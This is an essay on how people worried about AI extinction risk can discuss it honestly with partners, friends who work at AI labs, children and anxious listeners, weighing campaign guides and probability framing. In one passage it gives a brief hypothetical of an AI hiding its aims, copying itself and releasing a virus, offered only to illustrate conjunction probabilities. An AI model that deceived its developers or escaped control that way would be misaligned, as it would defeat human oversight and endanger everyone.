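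Minson and Monin studied undergraduates' opinions of vegetarians as a group, and people may be more generous towards a vegetarian they have known since school. AI also differs from meat because everyone who eats meat knows that an animal died, whereas someone who thinks AI risk is imaginary has nothing to feel guilty about. A meat eater is more like a friend who suspects that the danger is real and does nothing about it. If an advocate left a well-paid job to work on AI safety, this friend may hear a reproach whenever she mentions her day, and he is also the friend she would most like to recruit. She could tell him that she doesn't think any less of him, if that is true.

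### Leaving a partner who isn't worried

A man posting anonymously on LessWrong asked whether to leave his partner because she wasn't worried about AI. He had been reading the forum for years and was growing more alarmed. His partner, whom he loved, had an advanced technical degree. He sent her some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts, hoping she would take the danger more seriously, but she replied that the risks weren't a big deal. She thought good AIs would fight the bad ones, and that anything clever enough to cause trouble would see that cooperation benefits everyone. He found these arguments shallow and wondered whether he could stay with someone who didn't share his "concern for humanity's long-term future".

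Her arguments may have been better than he allowed. Her first was close to one Yann LeCun has made, and people usually reply briefly when sent reading they didn't ask for. But the people who replied to him mostly asked why he needed her to agree, rather than discussing AI.

One commenter asked whether he would be happy if his partner fully understood his worries and still didn't share them. If so, he could disclose his feelings and uncertainties along with his reasons. The commenter guessed that she was uncertain about the risk and had judged that worrying would make her unhappier and change almost nothing. Somebody who fully accepted the risk could sensibly make the same judgment. The commenter also suspected that the couple had already argued about it, and that hurt feelings were now affecting how both reasoned.

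Another reply said that he was confusing shared fears with shared values. He valued humanity's future, and nothing he had written suggested that she didn't. She had read a few articles and wasn't convinced that AI threatened it. The commenter, who was also somewhat afraid of AI, warned him not to cut himself off from people who shared his values because a community had made him anxious, and not to make a relationship conditional on her joining in. The commenter also said he should read about the BITE model and ask how cult-like his plan was.

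A man whose partner doesn't share his fear of AI could ask whether she would care if she came to believe in the danger. If she would be as frightened as he is, they disagree about facts. If she accepted his estimate of a 20% chance that everyone dies and said she didn't mind, they would disagree about values, and he would have more reason to be troubled.

But a disagreement about facts can still separate two people if it affects how they want to live. One commenter asked whether he was planning any big life changes that she wouldn't support. Suppose he wants to spend their savings, move to San Francisco and put off having children, and she wants a child next year. They may be unable to compromise, however much they respect each other. Leaving her for that reason would be sad, but he wouldn't be punishing her for her beliefs. People also part over religion or where to live.

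It would be different if he threatened to leave to change her mind. She could say she now took AI risk seriously, but she couldn't come to believe it just because she wanted to keep him. John Locke made this objection to religious persecution in 1689. Jonas Proast, an Anglican clergyman, replied that force could still make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore, and an ultimatum might get her to read Yudkowsky's posts carefully. But she would be reading them to save the relationship, so she would have a reason to find them convincing whether or not they were. If she then agreed with him, he couldn't tell why, and he would have lost a partner who felt free to tell him he was wrong.

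### Shunning people who build AI

Some advocates treat friends who work at AI companies differently. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI development. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she told people who had joined such companies to make them safer that they were deluded and should quit. She went further in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, telling people who work for AI labs that "we will not be friends" and that she would avoid parties where she had to be nice to them. She said they could still contact her with damaging information or for help leaving.

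She argues mainly that one worried person who joins a company of a thousand, with investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, won't change it and will probably be changed by it. She also argues that such jobs keep people quiet. Employees may have signed agreements not to talk, people who want a job there avoid giving offence, and others defer to friends who work there and assume that the company must be all right. If she is correct, staying friends with these employees discourages people from criticising the companies, so it isn't a purely private matter.

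Others who know the field support part of this. In a discussion on *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a former OpenAI employee said the companies had made it uncool to say that racing ahead might kill everyone, and that peer pressure, money and status affect even people who think they are immune. Someone who replied to her farewell post, unsure whether to agree with her, thought fear of social risk was the major reason more people didn't openly oppose working at the companies.

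In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working*, Geoffrey Miller argues that people who say AI companies are endangering every child, but stay friendly with the staff, look as if they don't believe it. If someone threatened your children, he reasons, you would denounce that person and get others to do the same. Miller therefore wants advocates to stigmatise and ostracise the people who work at AI companies. Once those people have suffered enough, he would offer them a way back if they blew the whistle on their former employers and joined the campaign.

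In *Agrippa's Shortform*, Agrippa also saw a strong argument for ostracism but applied it to fewer people, exempting those who think safety research requires more capable systems. Agrippa objected to effective altruists treating ordinary work on those systems as normal while believing it might be the worst thing anyone could do.

### What their opponents answer

Several people who replied to Elmore defended working at AI companies. One forum member, calebp, listed as benefits well-resourced safety research, influence on colleagues and on how companies use their systems, and the chance to warn governments. He didn't claim that these always outweigh the downsides. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought some people, but not everyone, should keep a professional and social distance from the companies. He also complained that Elmore's forceful style pushed readers towards a conclusion without giving them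 much information to judge it by.

Other critics accepted much of the moral case but disliked how she and Miller applied it. One was willing to tell an engineer that the work was evil, but not that the engineer was, because calling people evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Miller answered that advocates had tried respect and open conversation for a decade, and AI had still advanced faster than safety.

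Elmore also calls out individuals by name. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, he published a long explanation saying that AI had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. According to FOOM Magazine's *The moral critic of the AI industry*, Elmore responded "Sellout", while the interviewer felt Carlsmith deserved at least some understanding. Liron Shapira, who supports PauseAI US, challenged her on his podcast in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. He thought it wrong to speculate publicly about someone's private motives, even with only a 1% chance of being mistaken. Elmore replied that the AI industry depends on people giving it the benefit of the doubt.

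The campaign also loses some of its supporters by shunning people. One reader of Elmore's farewell post, who had given PauseAI $30,000 partly because of her earlier writing, told her it wasn't a good idea to write off people like them.

It is unclear whether blame changes anyone's behaviour. The OpenAI employee who answered Miller doubted that the tactic would work, and compared it to the animal rights group PETA's approach to veganism. Other commenters had by then brought up Adolf Eichmann, a comparison that the employee, who had lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust, found abhorrent. People who are being blamed have a motive to say that blame doesn't work, but some measured evidence also supports the employee's doubt.

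*The cost of attributing moral blame* combines three experiments in which meat-eaters read about suffering on factory farms. Some saw a title and opening that blamed them for it, and others saw one that absolved them. The blamed readers had less favourable attitudes towards giving up animal products (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations) and were less inclined to do so (0.18). The effect on attitudes would put the average blamed reader at about the 42nd percentile of the others. This is a small effect, and the experiments compared blame with absolution rather than with silence. They also didn't test the effects of years of ostracism, or whether students would decide against applying to an AI company if their friends would despise them for it.

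### Does contributing to the danger justify more pressure?

What an advocate can fairly hold against a friend depends on both what the friend believes and what the friend does.

| | Doesn't build AI | Helps to build AI |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the danger is imaginary | Disagrees about the facts, and endangers nobody by disagreeing | If the advocate is right, does harm without meaning to |
| Thinks the danger is real | Agrees and does little, as most people do about most problems | Knowingly takes part in something that may kill everyone, perhaps hoping to make it safer |

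The LessWrong poster's partner belongs in the top left. Even if she changed her mind completely, nobody would be safer unless she also did something. A friend who builds AI may be endangering other people, and even a very tolerant person can object to that. This justifies saying things to an engineer that would be unfair to say to someone who merely doubts the risk. "I think your work is wrong and I wish you'd stop" is a reasonable remark to a cousin who trains models at OpenAI, but it would make no sense to a cousin whose job has nothing to do with AI.

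Making the friendship depend on a resignation is much harder to justify. People usually put pressure on someone who endangers others in order to reduce the danger. But when another forum member asked Elmore what would happen if all the effective altruists left the AI companies, she answered that almost nothing would change there. She thought the benefit would be a clearer and less compromised safety movement. If so, an advocate who drives one cousin out of a job can't claim to have made anyone much safer. The advocate would be giving up the cousin mainly as a signal to other people, who may never hear about it.

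A widespread stigma could have a larger effect by making it harder for companies to hire. An advocate who shuns acquaintances at parties adds to that stigma with little harm to herself or them. Shunning a brother or an old friend does far more harm to both people without adding any more to the stigma.

The advocate might also be wrong about AI, or about this job. In 2016 Elmore thought it made sense, on balance, to try to put safety people into OpenAI, and she changed her mind when the company changed. A cousin at Anthropic might believe just as sincerely that careful people have to stay, and that anyone who pressures them to leave makes a catastrophe more likely. If contributing to the danger were enough to justify shunning someone, each could justify shunning the other. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone may still think the risk of being wrong is worth taking, but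 other people can fairly ask how she came to be so certain.

Mill distinguished between avoiding people and punishing them. By that distinction, a mother who can't bear to chat over dinner with a friend who builds AI is free to stop going to the dinners, but she would be pressuring him if she offered to come back on the condition that he resign.

Even someone who wants a friend to quit his job at an AI company has a practical reason to keep the friendship. If all his worried friends drop him, the employee has only colleagues left, and they are unlikely to encourage him to resign. A forum member called Jason, who took Elmore's warning about corruption seriously, suggested that employees protect themselves by making sure that enough of their friends have no tie to the company. He also suggested that they live well below their salaries, so that they can afford to leave, and say publicly what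 would make them reconsider and what would make them go. Elmore's offer to help people who want to leave is useful, but someone who is only beginning to have doubts may not be ready to ask for it.

One of Miller's critics supports stigma against working at AI companies and has taken his mother to protests outside them. He asked how to hold a firm moral line with people he knew without immediately ending all his friendships. An advocate could tell a friend once, plainly, that she thinks his work at an AI company is wrong. She could refuse to toast his promotion or help him recruit, but still come to his birthday. She could also ask him what would make him resign, and get him to write it down. If it happens, he may have reasons to pretend it hasn't, and she can remind him of what he wrote.

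## How to describe a catastrophe that may not happen

A computer science student told their mother that they wanted to do a PhD to help people. When she asked how a PhD would do that, the student mentioned reducing existential risks. "Whoa," she said, and the student suggested that it might not be so bad. She then asked what would happen if AIs didn't have good goals, and the student admitted that the AIs could kill off humanity. The student had first played down the danger, then made it sound larger than they could explain. They asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for something better to show her.

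### What the guides advise

Campaign groups have published advice on talking about AI risk. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, published *How to discuss AI Risks*, and ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* covers similar topics. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* describes the tone its members should take, and its *Core messaging and talking points* is a playbook for any audience "from a journalist to a neighbour". People on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have added advice from their own conversations.

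| | Center for AI Safety | ControlAI | PauseAI | Forum writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to open | With shared values, such as wanting technology to work | With worries the listener already has | With AI that people already see, such as chatbots writing emails | Some with today's failures, others with the listener's own interests |
| Scenarios | Real incidents, without hyperbole | Comparisons with bridges, aircraft and nuclear power | Not science fiction first | Build up from real systems |
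| Feelings | Tell your own story and offer hope | Appear calm and reasonable | Show worry and anger, and inspire hope | Don't hide what frightens you |
| When to stop | No rule, though nobody likes a lecture | No rule | No rule | When you notice that you are repeating yourself |

All three groups tell advocates to avoid jargon, but replacing a technical term can change a claim's meaning. The Center for AI Safety suggests saying "human extinction" instead of "existential risk", which also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. An advocate who puts existential risk at 20% might put extinction at only 8%, so she would have to change the number along with the term.

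A frightened advocate can't follow both ControlAI's and PauseAI's advice on showing feelings. If she appears calm, she hides something her friends might want to know. PauseAI's advice is more honest for someone who is worried and angry, but an advocate who feels neither would be acting if she followed it.

PauseAI's own pages also give conflicting advice. Its strategy is to emphasise uncertainty and never say that AI will take over or that human-level AI will arrive in a given number of years. But its *Take action* page tells people to leave out hedges and caveats unless someone asks. The playbook says surveys consistently show that most AI researchers expect transformative AI within a decade. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median estimate for when AI would outdo people at every task was 2047, though their estimates may have shortened since.

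The advice against caveats makes some sense, because PauseAI doesn't want worried people to sound unconcerned. But an advocate can state both her fear and her doubts plainly, as in "I'm really scared of this, and I could be wrong." Caveats may even help. A commenter on *On presenting the case for AI risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, retells the story of a blogger who warned that ultrasonic humidifiers fill the air with harmful particles. Readers were hostile, but the hostility disappeared after he rewrote the post to concede that the machines don't always make particles and that the particles might not do harm.

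ControlAI and PauseAI say little about when to stop trying to persuade someone. ControlAI teaches "bridging", in which a speaker acknowledges a point and then steers back to their own message, as politicians do in interviews. Its model reply to a sceptic is that the chief executives of AI companies are worried too. If a man asks his sister why a machine would want anything and she replies that chief executives are worried, he will notice that she hasn't answered him. PauseAI tells members to answer people's questions "and get them to act". A LessWrong writer comes closest to a rule for stopping, advising advocates to pause when they notice they are repeating a point, and to tell people only what they want to learn, which lets the listener end the conversation by losing interest.

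None of the three groups cites a study showing that its advice works, and the Center for AI Safety cites no studies at all. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* mentions some research, including a finding that about 80% of people in disasters show "normalcy bias" and carry on as if nothing were wrong. But those people were ignoring tornado warnings or shutting down their computers in a burning tower, and doubting a forecast is different from ignoring an immediate danger. PauseAI attributes most doubt to biases like this one, which would explain disbelief in a false alarm just as well. It concedes that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, and asks advocates not to be too hard on people who remember this.

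An advocate should also offer only the hope she has herself, and check that it's up to date. The Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety*, a shorter version of its guide, recommends reassurance because it makes the topic "feel solvable", but that doesn't show that the problem is solvable. The longer version offers as good news that the US AI Safety Institute tests major models before release. The Commerce Department renamed that institute in June 2025 and dropped "safety" from its name.

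### A number, a deadline and other people's numbers

An advocate who gives an estimate of the risk should say what outcome it refers to and what period it covers. The period is easily lost when others repeat the estimate. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next decade. Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026), citing The Washington Post, described what was apparently his post and reported that an Anthropic researcher saw a chance above 10% that AI "could" kill all humans, but it gave no period.

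The period that a risk estimate covers changes its meaning a great deal. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly the chance that an American aged 60 will die of any cause in the next year. If a speaker means 10% by 2100, the yearly risk is only about 0.14%.

Hardly anyone thinks the risk is spread evenly over time. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years may see almost no danger before then and a great deal soon after. Dividing by ten gives a sense of scale, but she should also say when she expects the dangerous years.

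Vague words for probability cause more trouble than numbers do. In a 1951 report, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. "A real chance that AI kills us" is just as ambiguous. But nobody should invent a number to sound rigorous. An advocate can say "somewhere between 2% and 20%, and I couldn't defend either end", or that she has no figure but is worried anyway.

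Even a clearly stated probability may not determine how frightened a listener feels. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 for a 99% chance. When the risk was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18. A friend who pictures her children dying may be as frightened by a 1% risk as by a 30% risk.

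The listener also needs to know how the advocate's number compares with other people's. ControlAI supplies worried quotations from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Someone who hears all four in a row will assume that the experts agree. Amodei's quotation gives a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation", which isn't necessarily extinction and has no date. An advocate could correct the impression that experts agree by adding the 5% median from the 2023 survey and naming a prominent sceptic, which takes one sentence. ControlAI recommends presenting several viewpoints "when appropriate", and it is always appropriate when a brother is trying to decide what to believe.

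### Stories and how likely they sound

When someone asks how AI would kill everybody, the advocate may answer with a story, but a story can be unlikely even when every step in it is likely. In one version, a company lets AI take over its research, and the AI hides its real aims, copies itself onto other computers, gains control of a laboratory, and releases a virus. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, the chance falls to about 11%.

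People often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, because detail makes it easier to imagine. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1982 on professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. But the average estimates were 0.47% for the invasion followed by the break and 0.14% for the break alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, so the break seemed more believable. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect. Describing a virus from a hijacked laboratory can likewise make "AI kills everyone" more believable to a listener who doubted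 it.

Advocates can reasonably reply that the 33% applies to only one story, and a catastrophe could come about in many ways. If there were three independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes a claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps, doubting each a little, and forgetting the other ways it could come true.

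Both mistakes are easy to make with real estimates. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave them chances of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his total above 10%. Reviewers who put their own numbers on the same steps got totals from well under 1% to above 75%. Carlsmith's steps were broad enough to fit many different stories. One, for example, was that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones. The routes also have to be really separate. If three stories all begin with an AI escaping its company's control, none of them can happen unless it escapes.

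Refusing to tell any story doesn't work well either. A commenter on *On presenting the case for AI risk* pointed out that today's failures are what you'd expect from a young field, and asked how they would end up killing everyone instead of getting fixed. An advocate needs some answer, and she can tell a story if she says that it is one example, that this exact version probably won't happen, and that her estimate of the risk includes other ways a catastrophe could happen.

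Stories may also persuade people more than explanations do. In Wilson's small study of four texts, a story about humans gradually losing control raised concern by an average of 1.88 points on his scale, while an explanation of how AI pursues its goals too literally raised it by 1.24. The differences could easily be due to chance. If they are real, advocates have reason to be careful, since a good story would also make a false claim more persuasive.

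### Making it bigger or smaller

PauseAI suggests making the end of the world personal for a listener who doesn't much mind about it: "All the people you care about will die." Just before this, it supposes that the chance of extinction is 1%, so in context the sentence describes what extinction would mean. Few people would notice that context at a dinner table, but an advocate could make the sentence accurate by changing "will" to "would".

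Parents can also exaggerate when they warn their children about AI. In *Jim VandeHei's note to his kids*, the chief executive of Axios tells his family he is "certain" that AI will upend their work and lives in "months, not years". He is writing about jobs rather than extinction, and he says he doesn't want to frighten them. But his children know that he talks to the people who run AI companies, so they may take "certain" literally. If he had written "I now expect" instead, he would have left them room to doubt the timing.

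People who worry about seeming mad are more often tempted to understate the danger than to exaggerate it. The LessWrong poster who considered saying "mildly concerned" wondered whether that would make people care more. It probably wouldn't, because a friend who knows nothing about AI will judge the danger partly by how worried the advocate seems. She also loses his trust if he later finds out that she can't sleep for worry. She could instead say, "I'm very worried about it, but let's not spoil lunch," which is true and just as short.

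Softer language can put more pressure on the listener. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* noticed that a speaker who uses phrases such as "we can all agree" decides the matter for the listener.

The student with the startled mother got similar advice to make a smaller claim. One person on the forum guessed that explaining the risk directly would excite about 20% of people and freak out the other 80%. This person said the usual approach with family and friends was to talk about researching "safe and fair AI", with catastrophes as one example among several.

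Whether "safe and fair AI" is an honest answer depends on the question. If a neighbour asks what the student does, it is a reasonable short answer, provided that the work has something to do with fairness. But the student's mother had asked why they wanted a PhD. The reason was the risk of extinction, and an answer about fairness would have given her a false one, which she might have repeated to her friends.

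### When a familiar opening hides the point

*On presenting the case for AI risk* describes conversations, mostly with engineers, that start with the failures of systems they already use and bring up catastrophe only at the end, almost as an afterthought. The author recalls hardly any pushback and says that listeners often work out the larger danger by themselves. A commenter reported the same experience, but said that nobody who agreed had then done anything differently unless they were already in effective altruism.

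Soares wants advocates to be more direct. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he and Yudkowsky give four reasons not to talk about job loss or terrorism instead:

1. It isn't honest, and listeners can tell, because people argue badly for things they think are secondary.
2. It is probably unnecessary, since direct talk goes down better.
3. Solving the lesser problems won't solve the main one.
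4. There may be no time to lead people gently from one to the other.

Soares recalls dinners at which people worried about AI brought up terrorists using chatbots. An elected official replied that he was much more afraid of AI improving itself and wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

Both sides have only anecdotes, and both could be right about the people they met. An official who already fears superintelligence doesn't need a gentle introduction, while an engineer who tests hospital software may prefer to start with software. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because the engineers still hear about catastrophe before the conversation ends.

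An advocate can start with deepfakes if she cares about them and raises her main worry before she asks for anything. If her uncle signs a petition thinking it is about fake videos, when she wants it to stop superintelligence, she has concealed her purpose from him. She has also misled him if he says, "So we just need a law on fake videos," and she nods, even if every example she gave was real.

The advice to listen first has a similar weakness. The Center for AI Safety calls people's existing concerns "natural entry points" and says that worries about unemployment are often worries about losing control over one's life, but they are often also worries about paying the rent. If a sister has just lost her job to a chatbot and wants to talk about it, an advocate who is waiting for a chance to bring up superintelligence isn't really listening to her.

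### Saying what would change your mind

Advocates and sceptics can both read almost any news as support for their own side. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes an interview in which J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, considered whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign, since Vance seemed intent on a race. Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real issue. After a similar disagreement with a friend about why a Californian AI bill had failed, Soares concluded that if they could both fit the event to their views, it wasn't evidence for either view.

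Saying in advance what would change one's mind makes this harder. A useful statement includes an event that could plausibly happen, a date, and how far one's estimate would move. An advocate could say, "I'm at 20%. If, by the end of 2028, outside experts can reliably check what these systems are aiming at, I'll go down to 10%."

Suppose an advocate puts the risk at 20% and would lower her estimate to 10% if she got some piece of good news. If she thinks the good news has an even chance of arriving, she should raise her estimate to 30% if it doesn't, because her present estimate should equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their probability. If she gives the good news only one chance in five, she should raise her estimate to 22.5% if it doesn't arrive. An advocate who would be reassured by good news but no more worried by its absence has set her present estimate too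 high.

She may not know what would change her mind, especially if she came to her view gradually, and she can say so. Admitting this is better than making up a test she would later ignore, and it gives her listener a reason to treat her estimate with more caution.

### Children

Paediatricians and school psychologists have long advised parents on how to talk to children about frightening news, mostly disasters and shootings. The American Academy of Pediatrics suggests first asking what the child has heard, then giving basic facts without graphic detail. The National Association of School Psychologists says young children need brief, simple information along with reassurance that home and school are safe. It also recommends keeping to normal routines.

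In *Let’s have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI*, Jack Bernard and Pam McNall apply similar advice to AI. They suggest asking, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?", because the real fear is often smaller than the headline. They warn that a child who hears "Don't worry about it" learns not to bring the worry to that adult again. McNall's company provides character-education programmes to schools, so she has an interest in their call for more teacher training, and they cite no research. Asking first is still sensible, because a nine-year-old who has heard that an AI escaped may be picturing a robot in the garden, a fear that a parent can quickly address.

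Reassuring a child about AI is harder than reassuring one about a disaster in another country, when a parent can truthfully say that the child is safe. A mother who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 20% doesn't need to give that number to an eight-year-old. She can't promise that nothing bad will ever happen, but she can say that nothing is going to happen tonight, that today's AI can't take over the world, and that many adults are working to keep it that way.

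Reassurance easily goes too far. Bernard and McNall's example of a simple answer tells a child that very clever people share the worry and have therefore slowed down and begun to check their work more carefully. OpenAI did pause training of its latest models in September 2026, as the Associated Press reported, but its rivals kept releasing new ones. A child old enough to read the news could find this out. It would be more accurate to say, "Some people who know a lot about it are worried and some aren't. The worried ones are trying to make it safer, and that's a job for grown-ups."

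PauseAI wants every listener to feel responsible, on the grounds that there are "no adults in the room". Telling a child this is cruel, and it is hard even to tell an adult. If a teenager asks her father directly whether he thinks AI will kill everyone, he should give her his real opinion and tell her that many experts disagree with him. He should discuss his own panic with another adult.

### Listeners who are already frightened

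A content writer who was prone to anxiety tried ChatGPT and began to fear for her job. She read up on AI, came across Geoffrey Hinton, and began to wonder whether it would kill her. She looked for someone less bleak but found Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic than Hinton. After a month of searching for a moderate consensus, she wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she was using every free second to look up the timelines and p(doom) of anyone who sounded credible. It was like getting a diagnosis from 30 different doctors. Her family thought the idea that AI might kill her was ridiculous, and she could no longer see the point of saving money or looking for a better job.

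She had asked how other people coped. One person replied kindly that writing about her confusion was useful. But several commenters argued about whether a supervolcano was a fair comparison and what "plausible" meant.

Researchers have only begun to study distress like hers. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026) reviews the psychiatric literature and counts fear of catastrophe as one of five kinds of anxiety about AI, alongside fears about jobs, adapting, surveillance and what makes humans special. AI anxiety isn't a recognised diagnosis, and few studies have tested treatments for it. Jo warns that people who search for information to calm themselves can end up more anxious, because they keep finding alarming stories. She suggests choosing a few reliable sources, limiting the time spent on them and not searching before bed.

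Other evidence shows that such distress exists but not how common it is. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a younger person who panicked after reading experts on extinction, feared for their family and lost their sense of meaning. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which sorts social media comments about harm from AI, lists stories of existential threat among the triggers for chronic stress and panic. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports an average score of 69.6, on a scale from 21 to 147, in a sample of 3,270 adults designed to match the population. But the scale measures anxiety about things like learning to use AI and losing work to it, not about extinction.

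Therapists say the subject comes up more often. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*, about half the therapists at a workshop in Oregon said clients had raised existential worries about AI. One mother of three with obsessive-compulsive disorder thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people were using AI to make sexual images without consent. She felt that if she kept thinking about it, she would somehow be safe. Her therapist helped by reminding her that she couldn't control some things. A Silicon Valley therapist quoted in The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* said she had never seen "an existential threat like this" in her career, though therapists there are likely to see more anxiety about AI than most.

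In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), a therapist says that it is reasonable to be concerned and that the worry becomes a problem when it consumes a person's days. This distinction is useful because it doesn't depend on who is right about AI. Therapists often treat anxiety by helping patients see that they overestimate a danger, which works well for a fear of flying because plane crashes are known to be rare. Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, but a therapist can still help someone who is too worried to sleep.

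An advocate has to talk about AI risk differently with an anxious friend. Giving a probability is usually good practice, but a friend who collects probabilities may hear one and go looking for another. The advocate could answer once, if asked, and then say that a new number won't settle anything. She shouldn't send articles or tell detailed stories, and she certainly shouldn't make her friend feel responsible for saving the world. Going for a walk together and talking about something else would help more. A friend who stops eating or talks about not wanting to live needs a doctor.

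The content writer's family found her fears ridiculous. They had perhaps seen her panic before, and they may have been right about AI. But their reaction left her with nobody to talk to except strangers online, most of whom were more worried than she was. Her family could have told her they didn't believe it and still asked how she was sleeping.

### Two messages rewritten

Both of the messages below are invented. A man sends this one to his family's group chat:

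"AI is going to kill us all within ten years and every expert knows it. It'll hack the power grid, then release a virus, and nobody will be able to stop it. You need to wake up."

He really puts the chance at about 10%. He could write:

"My rough guess is that there's about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from us in the next ten years. The typical AI researcher in the best-known survey said 5%, with no deadline, and some think the idea is silly. I don't know how it would happen. If by 2030 outsiders can properly check what these systems are aiming at, I'll be much less worried. I'm happy to talk about it, or not."

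The revised message leaves out the power grid and the virus, because they made the message more vivid without making it more likely to be true. It is less exciting, and his cousins may not reply, but if they do, they will be responding to what he actually thinks.

The second message is the student's answer to their mother, if they had taken the forum's advice: "I want to work on safe and fair AI, you know, making chatbots more reliable." Suppose the student thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe in their lifetime. A better answer would be:

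"I'm doing this mostly because I'm scared that AI could get out of our control one day, and it might even kill everyone. I'd guess there's a 5% chance of that in my lifetime. Plenty of researchers think that's too high, and others think it's far too low. I'd like to help make it less likely. If the problem looks much easier by the time I've finished, I'll do something else."

Few people talk to their mothers in paragraphs like this, so the student could say only the first sentence and save the rest for the mother's questions. She may well say "Whoa" again, and then the student can ask which part worried her.
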